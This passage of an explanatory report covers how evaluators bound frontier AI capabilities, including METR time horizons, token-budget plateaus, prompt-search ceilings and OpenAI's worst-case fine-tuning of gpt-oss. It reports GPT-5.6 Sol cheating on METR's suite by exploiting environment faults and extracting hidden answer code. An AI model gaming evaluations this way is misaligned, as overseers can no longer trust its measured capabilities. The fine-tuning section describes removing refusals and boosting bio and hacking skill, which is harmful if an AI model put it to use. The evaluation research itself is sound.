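|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, revised suite | January 2026 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first version | February 2026 | 14.5 | 6 to 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | March 2026 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |

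The first row shows a case where the method still worked. METR combined the interval in that row with other evidence to conclude that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, was a low-risk incremental improvement.

### How much the modelling matters

The resampled interval accounts for which tasks were in the suite, but not for the choice of curve or errors in the task lengths. METR tested these assumptions in an analysis of its own method, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, because estimates for a model near the edge of the suite are the most sensitive to them.

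| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | about 10 to 15% lower |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the model's time horizon falls even though it gets extra successes. This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. When a model does fail a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. The analysis also included several other curves, and reasonable choices changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

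The result for private tasks is lower almost entirely because it excludes a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores are therefore probably real, and the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Noise in the task lengths is harder to deal with. In the analysis, 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest lengths in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating to zero noise. It treats the result as a rough indication of scale, because adding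 a realistic amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Most of these changes lower the estimate, and nearly all leave it inside the published interval. That is mildly reassuring for a certifier, but correcting other errors can raise the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An upward shift of that size would raise the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 from 66 hours to about 150.

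Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, a model that reached it could cross it with very little further improvement, and the present tasks could not be used to predict this.

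### When the model cheats

In June 2026 another problem, cheating, made the upper limit almost meaningless. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

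| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not reported |

METR usually counts a cheating run as a failure. This is sensible for a lower bound, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task by permitted means. But a model that finds a shortcut may never attempt the real task, so the run doesn't show that it would have failed, and counting it as a failure is not safe for an upper bound. Discarding these runs is more accurate because it treats them as missing evidence, but it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

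METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### Running out of tasks that models fail

METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in the same month, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound, but could not obtain one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to bound the model by capability testing alone. It still called Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, drawing on the trend, some information from Anthropic and weaknesses seen in testing, such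 as occasional misreading of complicated instructions.

Results like this are the starting point for the argument that we are running out of benchmarks that can set an upper limit on what models can do. A benchmark can support such a limit only if it contains relevant tasks that the model fails. Models have been mastering new benchmarks faster each year, while replacement tasks have become slower and more expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so this would cost at least $160,000, and a METR researcher thinks specialist labour would bring the real cost to more than $1 million. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for several weeks to take a test, and models may master the tasks before anyone has finished building them. The researcher therefore thought it likely that,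 if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities by the middle of 2027.

One reply is that solving this problem takes money and effort, and developers have plenty of both. The January 2026 revision narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, and longer tasks should do the same for stronger models. Evaluators can also use unsolved research problems, which don't require measuring how long humans take, though each problem becomes much less useful once someone publishes a solution.

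The cost argument is strong against keeping one fixed test for years, but weaker against a programme that keeps adding tasks. However, if the new tasks are self-contained enough to score automatically, they may not resemble long projects, which usually depend on other people, changing goals and judgements about quality. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities people can measure and the ones they care about.

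In its latest update, METR tries to deal with both difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a broader set of tests of abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

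The best models still fail some tasks, but the clearest remaining failures are on work that people have to judge, which makes each trial expensive and the verdict partly a matter of opinion. If a model has no successes on such a task, the upper limit on its success rate still depends on the number of trials, and with few trials that limit is high.

If a model really has a dangerous capability, it will eventually succeed on a test of it. An accurate benchmark would then give no reassuring upper limit, however many hard tasks it contained.

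### What evaluators use instead

As benchmarks have stopped setting an upper limit on what models can do, evaluators have relied more on information from inside the companies. For example, Anthropic's tests for automated research could no longer rule out the next danger level for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not.

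METR's reports on later Anthropic models show the same change. METR (2026) based its 1 September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on past trends and material from Anthropic. The material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not aim to estimate a time horizon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures showed no sustained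 doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this.

The report on Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain about this.

Four days earlier, METR had published a much closer look inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal information that ordinary testing does not reach. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had most influenced them. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

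Inside information can reveal things that a benchmark can't, such as whether a company's researchers have handed their work over to AI. But an upper limit based on inside information is a judgement that outsiders mostly have to trust, rather than a calculation they can repeat. For example, "unlikely to automate AI research" is an estimate of an upper limit with no stated error rate or task length.

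### Measuring how much a model helps people

A randomized trial can also give an upper limit, but on how much a model helps people rather than on what it can do alone. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare their results. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference gives the upper limit on that help.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its genetic material.

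Of the people with language models, 5.2% (four of 77) completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% (five of 76) of those without. The difference was not statistically significant. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation from the counts, gives a 95% interval for the effect of the models from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A gain of 7 points would have doubled the completion rate, so the trial did not rule out substantial help.

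So few people finished the core set of tasks that the results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models modestly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it, and the upper limit on the benefit is a factor of 2.62 if the statistical model's assumptions hold.

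This is close to a bound for a named actor. The participants were novices, so the bound doesn't rest on the assumption that expert testers could get at least as much from the models as a novice could. But study volunteers may differ in persistence, money and time from people who intend harm. The interval also doesn't cover trained biologists, other laboratory procedures, or models released after mid-2025.

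## Adding compute, attempts and better prompts until the gains stop

A score that stops rising however much effort testers add can look like a ceiling. This kind of reasoning works in a case from geometry, where Liu Hui found an upper bound on a circle's area using only polygons drawn inside it.

### Liu Hui's outer bound

Take an inner polygon with n sides and call its area A(n). Doubling the number of sides adds a thin triangle to each side, with its tip at the middle of the arc. Now draw a rectangle on the same side, just tall enough to reach that tip. The triangle fills exactly half of the rectangle. The rectangle's far edge touches the circle at the tip, so the rectangle covers the whole sliver of disk beyond that side. The disk therefore fits inside the polygon and its n rectangles, and the rectangles have twice the area that the doubling added:

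area of disk < A(n) + 2[A(2n) − A(n)] = A(2n) + [A(2n) − A(n)]

After each doubling of the number of sides, the area still missing is less than the area just added. The inner polygons with 96 and 192 sides have areas of 3.1394 and 3.1410. The last doubling added 0.0017, so the disk's area is at most 3.1427.

Liu Hui also noticed that each gain is about a quarter of the one before. If that continues, all the remaining gains add up to a third of the last one, which puts the area at 3.1415925. This estimate is thousands of times closer to the true area than 3.1427, but it is slightly too low, so it is not a valid upper bound.

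Testers who watch a model's score level off can make an estimate of this second kind. They have no theorem that limits what the next method can add. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 0.01 to 0.02 with the original CyberSecEval 2 prompt. Liu Hui's rule, applied to that rise, would have put the ceiling at 0.03, but the model reached 0.99 with Naptime.

### Raising the token limit

The most thorough study of levelling off is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It examines how models perform when they get far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. The team ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They added data that AISI had already collected on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten models on one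 set and five on the other. Those models included Claude Mythos Preview, and the study covered 12 models in all.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
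| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Separate hacking exercises | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold and ran each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the best one counted. A separate model ended the run if at least three submissions in a row were essentially the same.

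In the first condition, the model got the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission. In the second, it was told whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. The hacking tasks used only the second condition, which suits them because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. Someone who asks a model a hard biology question may have no way to check the answer.

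The researchers then measured how much the average score rose from the usual token limit to their own. Where published limits vary, they used the highest as the usual limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's limit | Mean gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
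| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, which is not in the study, divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits. McFadyen and colleagues describe TerminalBench as having little room for improvement beyond the usual limit, but they raised the limit by only 37%. Relative to the extra compute, the gain was almost as large as on FrontierMath.

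The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread around the mean gain was nearly as large as the gain itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was larger when models learned whether they were right (15.5 points) than when they did not (8.3 points).

### How much growth is left at the limit

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the token budget:

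remaining growth = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

On a log scale, a doubling is about three tenths of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301), so dividing the gain from the last doubling by 0.301 gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60% to 63% in the last doubling, its remaining growth is about 10 points. Anything below 1 point counts as weak growth in the study, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

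By this measure, most of the hacking curves had not levelled off. All ten models were still improving on the Cyber CTFs at 50 million tokens, and so were three of the five on The Last Ones. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably stopped improving because it was stuck, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench.

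The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the limit. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. HealthBench was the only benchmark where all six models levelled off within the usual budget.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks when the benchmark is small. FrontierMath had 12 tasks, so each curve rests on 60 runs. One run that first succeeds in the second half of its budget adds 1.7 points, which is a remaining growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. A growth below 1 therefore means that no run first succeeded that late. Zero late successes in 60 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9%, or a growth of about 16 points. Correlation between runs of the same task would raise these limits.

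In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) use a statistical test instead. They compare the same tasks at successive budgets and place the plateau after the last increase whose gain is significantly above zero. This is a sound way to detect gains, but a gain can fail the test because it is small or because there is too little data. Suppose a larger budget turns ten failures into successes and seven successes into failures on a set of 75 tasks. The net gain of 4 percentage points is not significant, yet the 95% upper limit on the true gain is about 13 points. A certifier needs that upper limit, which a significance test does not provide.

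Some of the curves in that study fall as the budget grows. The researchers made each model keep working until it had used the whole budget, and models often abandoned answers they had got right in shorter runs. If capability means the most a model can do, a larger budget cannot reduce it, because anyone with a large budget can stop early. The highest point on such a curve is a lower bound, and the decline after it gives no information about a ceiling.

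### Why fixed limits understate newer models more

Older models gained little from long runs. AISI explains in an earlier post on hacking tasks that many of these models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Since about November 2025, newer models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluations normally allow, and have solved tasks that no earlier model had solved. A limit that was generous for models a year ago can therefore stop newer models while they are still making progress.

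The June study supports this for some kinds of work. On the Cyber CTFs, the rank correlation between a model's release date and how quickly it gained from extra tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean every newer model gained faster than every older one. The correlation was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but no more than 0.2 on the other three benchmarks where the researchers measured it. The improvement came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less from using fewer tokens.

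The token budget also affects measured time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the institute's work, gives horizons for an 80% success rate on hacking tasks. The best models' horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing every new model at 2.5 million tokens underestimates both the current level and the speed of progress.

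A fixed token limit lowers performance most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run is in the thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, and in the millions for one that takes an hour. For a week of work, it is in the billions. At the price of $10 per million tokens assumed in the network intrusion claim, a run of a billion tokens would cost $10,000.

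A curve can be flat for a long time and then rise. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have seen no completed attacks at 5 or 10 million, and would have calculated zero remaining growth. The partial score for the 32 steps would have given them reason to doubt that result. But many dangerous tasks have no partial score, so testers can't tell whether a model is unable to do the task or hasn't had enough tokens.

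AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. It is also trying to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Both would help testers avoid budgets that are plainly too low, though the forecast would still be an extrapolation.

### Curves that flatten for other reasons

A score can stop rising because the model doesn't use the extra tokens it is allowed. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 left accuracy unchanged. But the average answer grew only from 290.4 tokens to 293.3, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of more thinking.

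The same thing happened on a larger scale in the AISI study. On HealthBench, at least 99.5% of runs ended before the limit of 10 million tokens because the model kept giving the same answer. Even on FrontierMath, only about 5% of runs used their whole budget. The flat curve on HealthBench shows that these models repeat themselves when a scaffold asks them to think again. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would do if something led them to spend the tokens on a new approach.

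Refusals can keep a model's score flat as compute increases. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models up to $2.10 of compute for each attempt at Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts it didn't refuse, but its 106 refusals brought its score down to 9.4%, which looks like a weak model's.

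How much a larger budget helps also depends on the test. In the same experiments, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, solved 76.1% of Cybench with a budget of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with $2.10. On a set of questions about investigating past attacks, doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Testers who ran only the second set might have concluded that a larger budget doesn't help this model with security work.

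How testers divide the compute matters too. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their runs to compare one long run with ten shorter runs, each with a tenth as many tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
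| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The clearest case is Humanity's Last Exam, where five of the six models had levelled off without feedback, but splitting the same budget raised the average by 19 points. Faulty grading can't explain much of this rise, because the automatic grader accepted only about one wrong answer in 2,000. The rise on HealthBench is less certain, because its grader makes large errors in both directions and taking the best of ten answers favours the ones it overrated. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out, but that would be true of an average, not of a best-of-ten score.

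The newest models gained least from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse. So no single way of dividing the compute gives the highest score for every model and task, and testers who want a high lower bound have to try several.

McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak growth should be read as "a property of our protocol". A different scaffold, different tools or another way of using the tokens might still bring large gains. They deliberately used simple, general methods and call their results a conservative lower bound.

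A plateau is still some evidence of a limit, depending on which other explanations the testers can rule out. The evidence is strongest when the runs really used the extra compute, the model did not refuse, there were enough tasks to reveal a small late gain, and several quite different scaffolds levelled off at about the same score. The plateau then supports an upper bound for those protocols up to the budgets tested. Extending that bound to an attacker with ten times the budget means assuming that the gains will not resume, and in The Last Ones they did.

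### Counting the prompt improvements nobody has found

The same problem arises with prompts. Testers can keep rewording a request until the score stops improving, but they don't know how many useful changes they have missed. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to estimate that number in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They mainly study which concepts one language model can explain to another in words, and this required the best possible prompt for each concept. Their method has five steps.

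1. **Collect prompt elements.** An element is a short instruction such as "no filler words". Most come from asking a language model for suggestions, and the rest come from the edits that GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, made during its own search.
2. **Test each one.** The researchers add it to a starting prompt and measure the change in the score.
3. **Build a prompt.** They add the helpful elements one at a time, starting with the most helpful, and keep the best combination. They then try removing elements and putting rejected ones back.
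4. **Estimate how many elements are missing.**
5. **Estimate what the missing elements are worth.** They fit a curve to the scores from step 3 and extend it to the estimated total.

The method works well as a search for good prompts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.643 with the prompt it found and 0.567 with the prompt GEPA found using the same number of calls to the model. The higher score is a better lower bound on what the model can do. Whether the method also gives an upper bound depends on its last two steps.

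Step 4 borrows from ecology. If a biologist's traps keep catching species that have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. If nearly every species has turned up several times, there are probably few. Let S be the number of different elements found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. The estimate, which the paper gives in a footnote, is

total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

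Suppose a search finds 40 elements, 12 of them once and 9 twice. The total is then 40 + (12 × 11)/(2 × 10) = 46.6, so about seven elements remain undiscovered.

This count errs low, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that element i turns up λᵢ times on average during a search, with the finds occurring at random. The expected number of elements that never turn up is the sum of e^(−λᵢ). The expected number that turn up once is the sum of λᵢe^(−λᵢ), and for twice it is half the sum of λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

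expected number never found ≥ (expected number found once)² / (2 × expected number found twice)

The two sides are equal only if every element is equally easy to find. The footnote's formula is the right-hand side with a correction for small samples, so it estimates the smallest number of missing elements that fits the counts. The true number can be far larger. If there were another 1,000 elements, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up during the whole search, there would be a 99% chance of finding none of them. The estimate would then still be about 47, although the true number would be over 1,000.

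Unlike Archimedes' rounding, an undercount of missing improvements is an error in the unsafe direction, because it makes the ceiling too low.

Elements that are hard to find may also raise the score more. On four of the five benchmarks Spangher and colleagues checked, elements found once raised the score more than those found at least three times. On HotpotQA, the average gains were 0.027 and 0.004, respectively. The fitted curve assumes that each further element adds less than the last, so it probably underestimates the gain from elements not yet found.

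The researchers tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the early part of each search and predicting the rest. The median error was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for predictions up to eight elements ahead and 0.03 for longer ones. But the median includes both overestimates and underestimates, while a ceiling fails only when the true score is higher. When the researchers used the level at which the fitted curve flattens as a ceiling, later scores in the same search exceeded it 27% of the time, compared with a target of 5%. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, they did so 56% of the time.

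They got closer to the target by requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already seen. With that rule and at least eight points to fit, later scores up to eight elements ahead exceeded the ceiling 2.4% of the time, though still 8.9% on one benchmark. However, on five of the six benchmarks the new ceiling equaled the best score already seen, which is also the lower bound, so the method assigned no value to the elements it estimated were missing.

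Even a well-calibrated version would cover only the declared search. The estimated total for one benchmark was 337 elements when Qwen3-8B proposed them and 1,061 when a stronger model did. The total also depends on how similar two instructions must be to count as the same element. Under a strict definition, nearly every new instruction was a new element, and the supply looked endless. The search also leaves out tools, further training, and changes that don't break down into short instructions, such as a different tone or persona.

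Spangher and colleagues accept this limit and describe their ceiling as "never a bound over all prompts". They point out that on a benchmark with fixed answers, the highest score over all possible prompts is 100%, presumably because one of those prompts contains the answers. For a dangerous task, the equivalent prompt would contain complete instructions, and a model that repeated them would have added nothing. An evaluator who wants a useful ceiling on prompting therefore has to state what the person writing the prompt already knows, and the ceiling is then a bound for that named actor.

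## Training the model to perform as dangerously as possible

Better prompts and larger budgets don't change a model's weights. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune them, so an upper bound on its capabilities must also cover fine-tuned versions. Tests of the released version can't establish that bound.

In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains the model before release as the strongest plausible attacker would, then tests the result. If the model still falls short of a dangerous level, the developer argues that the attacker's version would too. The developer's own staff serve as what Clymer calls the bounding adversary. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

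Specifying the attacker's resources matters even more for this claim than for one about prompts, because training can add abilities as well as bring out existing ones. With enough data and computation, an attacker could overwrite the weights completely, so no open-weight model has a useful ceiling that covers unlimited training. A certifier can ask the narrower question of how dangerous an attacker could make this model with far fewer resources than it would take to build a dangerous one from scratch.

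### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in two versions in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role itself, using the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, so it was probably more skilled than almost any real attacker of this kind. The result is meant to bound what such an attacker could get the model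 to do.

Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. The rest was meant to make it more skilled at biology and hacking. For biology, the model practised using a web browser and worked on specialist material. It got extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a successful attack reveals a hidden piece of text.

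OpenAI then compared the trained versions with o3, one of its closed models, which it had already judged to be below its danger threshold. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above |
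| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | below | below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below | below |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the questions that required long written answers because it refused to answer them. After training, it scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned that it refuses such questions, but not how well it could answer them.

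The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, where the gap between the trained model and o3 nearly disappeared on average. The trained model also averaged about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, with a browser.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. None of the team's other methods, such as imitating successful attempts by a stronger model, added more than four points. Most failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with security.

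The hardest tests were five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without help, including o3. (Wallace and colleagues report some success when models received hints, but OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports none.)

According to the model card, OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 on each network, the formula for unbroken failures gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the chance of success per attempt. For at least one success in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI uses for its main score, the limit is 70%.

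A test on which every model scores zero also can't show which model is closest to succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another set of hacking scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them a few months later, and the open-weight Kimi K3 has since done so too. These successes may reflect better models rather than better testing, but the 0% scores didn't indicate how soon models would succeed.

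### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. They fitted this curve to its scores:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

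This is probably a long extrapolation. OpenAI's standard procedure was 16 runs per challenge, and if the fit used those runs, 367 is about 23 times as many as the data cover. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it could never solve some of them, the true number would be higher, or the model would never reach 75%. A better scaffold could make the number much lower.

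Even if the figure of 367 is accurate, it estimates how many attempts an attacker would need and does not set an upper limit on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts when working privately, such as when searching open-source code for flaws. They expect that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

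### From o3's score to a ceiling for gpt-oss

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the company's "High" level in biology or hacking even after this training. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The argument that runs through o3 is a chain of three comparisons:

attacker's version of gpt-oss ≤ OpenAI's trained version ≤ o3 < High

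An attacker might train the model better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking set, for example, had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had found that more elaborate ones help with hacking. They also did no additional pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so they never tried restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The model card describes the hacking scores as likely lower bounds.

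Outside reviewers improved the work, but their influence was limited. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine. It declined one reviewer's proposal to apply a stronger scaffold to every evaluation because it expected little further gain.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic gains from further training, since gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. Such gains can be large, however. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real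 software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. K3 scored similarly, at 32%, on a different exploit benchmark in an evaluation that NIST, the US standards agency, published.

K3's limit turned out to be far above 33.3%. Moonshot isn't the kind of attacker assumed in the gpt-oss study, since it can build models of this size from scratch and may have spent far more than a few million dollars. But it announced that it would publish the weights by 4 November, which would give an attacker the result of that training for free. METR pointed to a similar case that OpenAI's assumptions excluded, in which a biology start-up does major retraining and releases the result for others to build on. The weakest part of OpenAI's assumptions is probably that the attacker's budget leaves out what others have already paid for.

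OpenAI's trained version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on some tests but not on others. It was a point ahead on tacit knowledge and tied on SecureBio's average. On professional hacking challenges it was only three points behind, according to the model card, and Wallace and colleagues describe some of their confidence intervals as several points wide. Both hacking scores allow 12 attempts per challenge, so an attacker who gave gpt-oss a few more attempts would probably close the gap.

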